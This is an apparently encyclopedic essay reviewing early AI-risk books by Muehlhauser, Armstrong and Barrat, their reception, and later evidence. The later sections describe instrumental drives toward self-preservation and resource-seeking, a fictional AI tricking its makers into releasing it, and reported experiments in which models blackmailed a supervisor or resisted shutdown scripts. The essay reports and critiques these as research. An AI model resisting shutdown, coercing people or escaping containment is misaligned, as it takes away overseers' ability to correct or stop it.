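Fragility is a separate claim from complexity. It means that leaving out a single value can ruin everything. An AI with all our values except the desire for variety might replay one perfect experience forever. An AI that didn't care whether anyone was conscious might fill the universe with discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

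If an AI misses one of a hundred equally important values, the loss depends on how the values combine. If they add up, 99 per cent of the total remains, but if they multiply, a single zero reduces the total to zero. MIRI used almost these figures when it announced Armstrong's book, warning that a wrong definition of consciousness could leave "roughly 0% of the value" rather than 99 per cent. Consciousness is the best case for multiplication, since it is hard to see what a world without it would be good for. The case is weaker for boredom, and Muehlhauser accepts that some omissions would do limited damage.

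Another objection is that the argument may apply to people as well as machines. People's values differ, so if small differences become fatal once a mind is powerful enough, a superintelligent version of a decent stranger might be nearly as dangerous as a machine. Armstrong thought that an extremely powerful human would indeed be a problem, but of a kind that people have more practice containing.

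### What Muehlhauser wanted done

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser compared humanity to a boulder on a mountain top. It could roll into extinction, a permanent world dictatorship that halts science, or an intelligence explosion that people control. He wanted work on AI safety to advance faster than work on AI capabilities so that humanity would reach the third outcome, but he thought safety work was falling further behind.

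He gives examples of the research he has in mind. A machine about to rewrite itself should be able to show that the new version will still serve its goals, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits how far a formal system can prove its own reasoning sound. A machine's goals may stop making sense when its model of the world improves, as the goal of saving souls would for someone who stopped believing in souls. If nobody settles moral philosophy in time, designers will need a way for a machine to act while uncertain about what is right.

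Muehlhauser asked readers to give money to MIRI or FHI, and to persuade researchers, philanthropists and clever young people to take the problem seriously. One reader remarked on "how hopeless this sounds", because people had failed to control the side effects of energy production even with decades of warning. The final chapter, *Engineering Utopia*, describes how good life could be if things go well. At another reader's suggestion, Muehlhauser added a warning that the real outcome would probably look quite different.

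### Armstrong's bear

MIRI commissioned Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* as a plain introduction. Armstrong wrote it in late 2012, but MIRI's staff had no time to turn it into an ebook for over a year. MIRI released it in February 2014 and told readers in *New eBook* to "forget lumbering Terminators".

Armstrong opens *Smarter Than Us* with a short story in which a Terminator takes on a true AI, and uses it to explain what people should fear. The Terminator is tall, strong and almost indestructible, so it resembles the predators that frightened our ancestors. He calls such a robot "nothing but an armed and armored bear" (Goodreads, *Smarter Than Us Quotes*), and people have long since beaten bears. In an August 2014 essay, *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, he compared humans with chimpanzees. Our brains are not much larger than theirs, but there are billions of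 us, with industry, and only a few hundred thousand of them. In the book he argues that a machine with superhuman skill in just one area, whether social, technological or economic, would probably come to dominate the world.

To control such a machine, we have to tell it what we want, and Armstrong thinks we are bad at that. He describes programming as learning to speak to "an alien mind", and notes that even the best software has about one error per ten thousand lines. He says that to write a safe AI, "we need to solve nearly all of moral philosophy".

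He gave an example in an interview with The Next Web, *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), a few weeks after the book came out. He imagined an anti-virus program whose goal is to let as few viruses as possible through by email. While the program is weak, it can only filter messages. If it becomes superintelligent, it could also kill everyone and shut down every computer. Nobody would then send emails, so no viruses would arrive and the program would meet its goal perfectly.

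Armstrong argues that the obvious fix, a rule against killing people, would not be enough. Even if programmers managed the hard task of defining "human", "life" and "death", a machine built to minimise deaths would seal everyone in concrete bunkers ten kilometres underground, on feeding drips, because any freer life would carry more risk. To prevent this, the programmers would have to describe a good human life, which brings back the problem of complex values.

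Armstrong called the anti-virus program "sort of a silly example". The example assumes that the program's goal concerns the number of viruses in the whole world from now on, and he doesn't defend that assumption. A filter that only checks each message as it arrives gains nothing from preventing the next one. Armstrong's reasoning therefore applies best to machines with large, open-ended goals, and he needs a separate argument that people would build those.

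He was much less sure than Muehlhauser about when any of this would happen. He told The Next Web that there was "no reason to suspect that these experts know what they're talking about" when they predict AI. Nobody had ever built an AI, so forecasters had never learned from their mistakes, and their predicted dates were scattered without a pattern across the next century and beyond. He didn't find this comforting, because someone who thinks that AI might take a hundred years should, on the same evidence, accept that it might take five. He and two colleagues also examined five famous predictions in an academic paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). One was by Steve Omohundro, whose articles Muehlhauser had read when he first became convinced of the danger.

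### The two books compared

Muehlhauser and Armstrong both use Legg's definition of intelligence and rely on the fragility of value, but they write for different readers. Muehlhauser wants sceptics to examine how they think, and he gives them footnotes, links and long quotations from Yudkowsky. Armstrong assumes only that the reader has heard of the Terminator. He tries to show that human-level AI is "plausible" and could become extremely powerful, while Muehlhauser says it is coming this century. Armstrong's caution makes his book easier to trust, but Muehlhauser gives a better idea of what safety researchers would do day to day.

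The readers who discussed Armstrong's book on LessWrong, in *"Smarter than us" is out!*, preferred it as an introduction. One, who didn't accept all of MIRI's arguments, called it the "briefest cogent summary" of them so far. Another learned nothing new but was glad to have something for complete beginners. A third thought it was exactly the short overview MIRI needed, and that Muehlhauser's book could serve as one only "to some extent".

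Several of them worried that an ebook from an unknown charity would not look credible. Muehlhauser replied that whether to print a paperback was roughly "the 20th most important decision I'll make this week", though MIRI later printed one. One reader planned to recommend nothing to ordinary people until Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out under Oxford's name. Outside this circle, the AI developer Ben Goertzel reviewed Armstrong's book in *H+ Magazine*. In reply, Armstrong defended analytic philosophy as a way to break the problem into parts and expose hidden assumptions in simple solutions.

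### Goals that nobody wrote

The main objection to both books today is that they assume programmers will give an AI an explicit goal. In his chapter on superhuman abilities, Muehlhauser expected designers to build machines from formal models of ideal reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson had already questioned part of this picture in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. He replaced "AI" with "descendant" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning that an AI may destroy what people value unless someone "specifically programmed" it not to. He thought the worry applied equally to any powerful descendants, machine or biological.

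Companies build today's leading models by training them on enormous amounts of text and then adjusting them until they give the kinds of answers the companies want, not by writing goals into them. Such a model can tell you not to put squid in a cake, and it would understand what sort of bike Niel meant. Muehlhauser was wrong to think that a mind that had not evolved with us "wouldn't know what not to do".

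People who defend the argument reply that knowing what humans want is different from wanting it. Armstrong's anti-virus program could understand that its makers want to live without sharing that goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training makes the problem harder, because engineers grow a model rather than design it. They can reward good behaviour, but they can't choose the goals behind it or reliably tell what they are, and a model that behaves well in training may stop doing so once it has more power.

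This reply keeps the conclusion but changes the argument for it. In 2013 the problem was how to state our values, and now it is how to make a machine act on values it already understands. Stories about careless wishes are poor evidence for the new problem. The fragility argument is also somewhat weaker, because a model trained on human writing seems less likely than a programmer working from a list to overlook something like boredom. Armstrong did consider the route that companies later took. He told The Next Web that someone might find a neat algorithm, feed it "a lot of data", and get AI very suddenly if it generalised well.

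### MIRI's retreat from outreach

On the day it released Muehlhauser's ebook, which advises readers to persuade people, MIRI announced that it would put much less effort into persuading the public. It had provisionally decided this in mid-2012, when it began negotiating the sale of the Summit. MIRI explained that it was not clear that more outreach would achieve much, and that FHI and CSER were now doing the work with the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge, which MIRI "cannot match". It cited the newspaper coverage of CSER as an example.

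Muehlhauser assessed the results in MIRI's *2013 in Review*, which gives some figures:

| Effort in 2013 | Result |
|---|---|
| *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, April to November | 1,379 purchases |
| Website for the same book | 2,336 visitors a month |
| General talks at universities and companies | About 15 to 40 people each |
| Newsletter | Subscribers rose from 9,152 to 10,024 |
| Paperbacks of the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | Over 2,500 given out, bringing perhaps 100 to 400 people a month to the rest online |

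The ebook sold about 170 copies a month, but buyers could pay nothing, so sales are an even weaker guide than usual to how many people read it. Muehlhauser thought the book was probably worth its small cost but had no specific evidence of any effect. He thought talking about superintelligence at networking events had achieved almost nothing, because people who didn't already know the surrounding ideas had too much to learn first. MIRI also invited several major journalists to two events that year, one of them a launch for Barrat's book, but got no major press stories.

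Indirect methods seemed to work better. Yudkowsky was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel that teaches scientific thinking through a very logical Harry, and MIRI paid his salary while he did it. When someone first did something useful for MIRI, such as donating or doing research, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had first come across the organization. The most common answer was the Harry Potter story, followed by Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. Muehlhauser thought that direct appeals attracted people who liked future technology, while the fiction attracted people who wanted to reason better, and that this second group was more likely to help.

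This is the theory behind the first half of his own book, but the evidence for it is thin. He kept an informal tally of people he happened to meet, and the story may have come up so often because it had far more readers than anything else MIRI produced. He warned that better data might overturn his conclusions. Armstrong had noticed a similar problem with the direct approach. People paid much more attention when he talked about everyone losing their jobs than when he talked about extinction.

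MIRI planned to cut direct outreach further in 2014, with exceptions for Armstrong's book and a few other projects. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made more people willing to discuss extinction, it returned to public persuasion and put policy and communications ahead of research. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in 2025, this time for a mass audience.

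## James Barrat's "Our Final Invention" and its reviewers

In October 2013, six months after MIRI released Muehlhauser's ebook, the New York publisher Thomas Dunne Books published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*. Its author, James Barrat, was a journalist from outside the field who had made television documentaries, many of them about ancient history, for National Geographic, Discovery and the American public broadcaster PBS. Because a commercial publisher took the financial risk of issuing it as a 336-page hardback, the book reached shops and newspaper reviewers, which a charity's ebook seldom does.

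Barrat came to the subject in 2000 while working on a film about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as he recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* He interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about intelligent machines. Clarke told him that humans steer the future because they are the cleverest creatures on the planet, and that anything cleverer would steer it instead. Barrat began asking AI developers what could go wrong. He explained in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017) that he wrote a book because a good discussion of AI holds too much information for a film. Much of the book consists of those interviews, with his own commentary between them.

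### The Busy Child

In the opening chapter, "The Busy Child", Barrat imagines an AI of that name rewriting its own program on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 per cent more intelligent. Its makers disconnect it from the internet as a precaution, but in two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. It then tries to persuade or trick its makers into releasing it, as a person locked up by mice might promise them cheese. Once out, it uses the world's matter for its own purposes, and people die as a result, though it bears them no ill will.

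Barrat's figures for the intelligence explosion are consistent with each other. A machine that improves by 3 per cent with each rewrite needs about 234 rewrites to improve a thousandfold, which takes two days at twelve minutes per rewrite. The constant 3 per cent is doubtful, because Barrat, like Good, gives no reason why improvements should stay equally easy to find.

Barrat is less careful with the nanotechnology that kills everyone. He writes that microscopic machines that copy themselves every minute and a half would number 68 billion after ten hours. They would reach that number in under an hour; taking ten hours would mean copying themselves about every 17 minutes. This error doesn't affect his argument, but a more serious problem is that the ending relies on machines nobody knows how to build.

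Barrat warns readers against attributing human motives to machines. He says it is a fallacy to expect a superintelligence to be homicidal like HAL or Skynet, and just as irrational to expect it to love us. Yet he asks readers to imagine themselves in the machine's position, and writes that it "wants its freedom". He also reports that Good, who was hopeful in 1965, later decided that superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity.

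### Why a chess robot would rob a bank

To explain why a machine without human motives would resist its makers, Barrat draws on Steve Omohundro, an AI developer who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Such a drive is a subgoal that a machine adopts because it helps with whatever goal the machine already has, and it need not involve any feeling.

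His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot. Its utility function, the rule it uses to score possible futures, counts the games it wins against good players. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 more games, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will unplug it first. An unplugged robot wins nothing, so the risk lowers its expected score by 100 games. It will therefore take any step that removes the risk and loses it fewer than 100 games, including killing the person at the plug, because its utility function doesn't penalise murder. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, since a machine that is switched off can rarely achieve anything.

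The robot also has a reason to acquire resources, even by robbing banks and breaking into other people's machines. Money buys chess books and tutors, and more computers allow a deeper search for good moves. The robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, because that would mean less chess. Omohundro concluded that it would behave like a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He proposed giving machines cooperative goals and backing those up with laws and enforcement.

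The robot in this argument has a goal that covers every game it will ever play, can foresee being unplugged, and evaluates everything by a single score. No chess program of 2013 fit this description. Much of the later debate about Barrat's book concerns whether real AI systems would fit it.

### The race and the defences

Barrat thought people would build such machines anyway because the rewards were so large. He told Smithsonian magazine that human-level AI at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history, since a company could run thousands of "PhD quality brains" day and night. Armies also had reasons to build them, and he counted 56 countries that had battlefield robots or were developing them. In his view, nobody could safely slow down, because the first self-improving machine might win outright.

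Barrat saw his own contribution as the warning that people would misuse AI long before it reached human level. His main examples were autonomous drones and the US National Security Agency's mass collection of phone and email data. Both were real concerns in 2013, but they involve people doing harm with tools and are not evidence that a machine would pursue its own aims.

Barrat also discusses the proposed defences, including Asimov's laws, which he covers in his first chapter. Ronald Bailey's *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, summarises most of them.

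| Proposed defence | Barrat's answer |
|---|---|
| Keep the AI off every network | It could talk its guards into letting it out |
| Make the first one friendly | Most leading laboratories ignore the problem, and the American military is paying for weapons |
| Program in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics | "Injure" and "robot" are too vague, and Asimov's plots depend on the laws going wrong |
| Merge people with machines | Many would refuse, and an independent AI would arrive first |
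| Abandon the research | Infeasible |

He was kinder to Omohundro's idea of "scaffolding", in which people prove an AI safe, use it to help design the next one, and repeat the process. But Muehlhauser's book had listed proofs of that kind among the unsolved problems.

Barrat wanted AI developers to follow the example of the biologists who suspended their work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules. He also wanted governments and companies to form a partnership like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He expected Google, IBM and the Department of Defense to guard their secrets and hoped public opinion would push them to cooperate, so his plan consisted mostly of getting people to read about the problem.

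### Who reviewed it

Several people who praised the book had a connection with its subject. Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm both reviewed it, although it describes their institute's work in some detail, and Muehlhauser called it "the best book yet written" on the century's most important problem. Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, opened his Scientific American review, *Our Final Invention*, by disclosing that he knew Barrat, had received a free copy from him, was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, and had done research that the book cites. On Macmillan's page for the book, *Our Final Invention*, four of the twelve endorsements come from Muehlhauser, Tallinn, Price and a former president of the Singularity Institute. A fifth is credited only to the website Singularity Hub, but presumably comes from Helm's review there.

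Neither Bailey nor Matt Miller, who interviewed Barrat on the radio, declared such a tie. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who discussed the book in *The New Yorker*, seems to have had none either. Independent reviewers weren't tougher on the book. Bailey called it "terrific" and Miller called it "indispensable", while Baum had serious complaints, as did Peter McCluskey, an investor who knew Yudkowsky's writing well and reviewed the book on his blog in February 2014.

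Reviewers disagreed about how gloomy the book was. Bailey wrote that Barrat considered Skynet "practically inevitable". The New York Journal of Books review called the book balanced, saying that it didn't forecast certain catastrophe and asked only for vigilance. Barrat himself writes in the first chapter that extinction is likely "if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now". He had named Skynet as an example of the wrong way to think, but Bailey's headline still framed the subject in terms of the films, and Smithsonian magazine put a picture of the Terminator above its interview with Barrat.

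### Do machines have drives?

Marcus doubted the argument's central claim, that every sufficiently complex system that pursues goals will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. He pointed out that the AI of 2013 had no such drives. He conceded that machines' goals might change as they got smarter, and thought Barrat was right to raise the matter. Omohundro's claim was only about advanced systems, so Marcus's observation didn't refute it, but this also meant that no observation possible in 2013 could have counted against the claim.

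The writer James C. Banks made a different objection in *Man vs. Machine*, in the Washington Examiner. He argued that a machine's drive has to come from people, and that it will avoid a hot oven only so far as a person has told it to. Omohundro's robot does get its goal from people, but once it can predict that damage would make it lose games, nobody has to give it a separate order to avoid damage. Banks had a better case against Barrat's talk of a machine that wants freedom than against the underlying reasoning.

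Researchers can now test Marcus's objection. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses two experiments in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). In the first, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In the second, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time and went on to answer more problems.

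An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutting down took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time.

Even if the models resisted shutdown only to finish their maths, that would largely fit Omohundro's argument, since his robot resists being unplugged so that it can keep playing chess. Two follow-up results fit his argument less well. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. The resistance also vanished when the researchers told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A machine trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting, unless it expected the replacement to do the job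 better. Confusion over conflicting instructions seems the likelier explanation for much of what Schlatter and colleagues saw.

The rates also differ from company to company. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) takes this as a sign that the behaviour comes from particular training choices and isn't inherent in language models. Omohundro had allowed that designers could counteract such drives. But if ordinary training can remove them, they are a fault that engineers have to look for, which is less frightening than the near-universal law Barrat presented.

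Thorstad also objects that an AI may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, could outweigh the value of staying switched on. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve if humanity died out. So even if machines usually avoid being shut down, it doesn't follow that they would do so when the result is a catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the step from "almost any goal" to extinction, but it doesn't show that a machine whose only goal is chess would be safe.

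*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest assessment so far. It graded 19 studies of eight properties that might let an AI escape control, based on whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered all of that property, and had findings that would hold outside the laboratory. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. There are positive results, but they come from artificial settings, and no study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Resource-seeking, the other half of Omohundro's argument, isn't one of the eight properties, and the self-preservation studies did not test it.

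Marcus's remark that AI shows no such drives is therefore out of date, at least for self-preservation in contrived settings. His doubt that every goal-driven system has these drives has held up rather well.

### Why the experts disagreed

Most AI researchers in 2013 were not worried, and Barrat had to explain why. Miller reported his explanation, without giving the other side, in a 41-minute programme, *Our Final Invention?* (2013), and a *Washington Post* column published the same day, *Artificial intelligence* (2013). Barrat said the dozens of people he had talked to all knew of the risk, but none spent any time on it. He blamed "normalcy bias", the assumption that what has never happened won't happen. He added that an alarming number of senior people in AI had retreats they could flee to.

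McCluskey (2014), reviewing *Our Final Invention*, thought Barrat was not curious enough about critics, whom he treated as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In McCluskey's experience, a critic who ignores one step of Yudkowsky's argument has often considered and rejected a different step, and sees no need to examine the rest. A book that skips those reasons will persuade few people who already have opinions.

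McCluskey thought the weakest claim was that an AI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on general AI dismissed this, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Barrat also paid little attention to a slower case in which the machine takes years, or to readers who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent. McCluskey also asked whether a very clever machine would follow its instructions literally or work out what its makers had meant. He suggested that a machine playing chess might ask a human referee whether it had won, and that software able to take over the world could surely handle an idea like that. He didn't claim to know the answer, but thought people on both sides had jumped to the one that suited them.

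Barrat did have an argument for readers who put the risk at 1 per cent. Allison Berke reports it in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the US Air Force's Air University: a small risk to humanity's existence matters more than a near-certain but modest one. Baum reasoned in the same way. He was "not so sure" as Barrat that trouble lay ahead, and his 2009 study had found researchers in general AI divided. But he thought a major AI event much more probable than a large asteroid strike, which already had NASA's attention. Berke complained that Barrat ignored earlier technological fears that had not come true. Nuclear weapons also inspired predictions of the end of the world, which cooperation and safeguards had helped to prevent.

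Baum's main criticism was that Barrat gave only half a chapter to solutions. He suggested looking for ways to stop people building dangerous AI, perhaps starting with a ban on high-frequency trading. Bailey also saw no "grand proposals" in the book but didn't mind, since he believed bans would drive research into the hands of rogue regimes and criminals. Miller wanted President Obama to announce a commission on AI in his next State of the Union address.

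### How far it reached

About 75 people, most of them close friends of the institute, came to MIRI's launch event in September 2013, which led to no major press story. MIRI also tracked purchases resulting from its staff's reviews. Muehlhauser's review, on Kurzweil's website, had about 8,500 page views in its first month and led to at least 20 purchases. Helm's led to at least 60 by 2 January 2014. These are minimum figures for two articles, so they are a poor guide to total sales, but they suggest that praise on sympathetic websites sold few copies.

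The book did better with the general press, and *The New Yorker* and *The Washington Post* both covered it within three months. Elon Musk later named it one of five books everyone should read about the future, according to Macmillan Speakers' promotional page, *James Barrat*. In Boing Boing (2017), the novelist Rob Reid called it the "gateway drug" that had led him to think about AI risk. The blogger who interviewed Barrat for Mountain Beltway said the book had made him want to stockpile food, and he preferred it to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an introduction.

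### "In as little as a decade"

The publisher's description said that AI could match and then surpass human intelligence "in as little as a decade". That decade ended in October 2023 without it happening. But Barrat was giving the earliest possibility, and by late 2026 he looks closer to the truth than the people who thought the idea absurd. The best systems now outdo most experts at mathematics and programming and can work unsupervised for long periods, though they still struggle with some things that people find easy, a pattern Barrat had discussed as Moravec's paradox. The AI developers he polled for the book gave an average date of 2045 for human-level AI, which now seems late. In 2017 his own estimate was about 2030, or possibly 2025.

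Barrat was less successful at guessing who would advance AI and how. In chapter one he lists Cycorp, Novamente, Numenta and Vicarious beside Google and the Pentagon's research agency, and expects progress to come from "cognitive architectures", designs for a whole mind. It came from deep learning instead, and Barrat said in 2017 that its speed had surprised everyone who followed the subject. He had also insisted that Google must have a project on general AI, although its research director, Peter Norvig, denied it. McCluskey objected that Barrat's only evidence was that Google would have liked to have one. Barrat guessed well despite this poor evidence, since Google bought the AI company DeepMind a few months after the book came out.

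### What Barrat has argued since

Barrat reissued the book in 2023 with a new preface. He wrote that he was glad many researchers had joined in the warning, but frightened by how freely companies were releasing powerful models. He followed it in September 2025 with *The Intelligence Explosion*, which has three chapters on Good's idea and several on the chatbots and image generators that had appeared since.

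The newer problem in that book is that nobody understands how these systems work. Barrat explained in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* that their makers can see the training data and the output but can't explain what happens in between, and that larger models develop skills nobody planned. The systems also produce invented facts that sound completely certain. He gives the example of a chatbot citing a study on chocolate and memory by a Stanford scientist who doesn't exist.

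Barrat still makes the older argument, imagining an AI that cures cancer by eliminating people and saying that AI has never shown common sense. That last claim was reasonable in 2013, but it poorly describes models that can usually tell what a request means. He has become firmer on policy, and now asks for strong oversight and regulation where he once hoped for a conference and a partnership.

Barrat has also become gloomier. Publishers Weekly's review of his later book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". The reviewer found few alternative perspectives in the book, as McCluskey had in *Our Final Invention*, and thought it "frightens more than it convinces".
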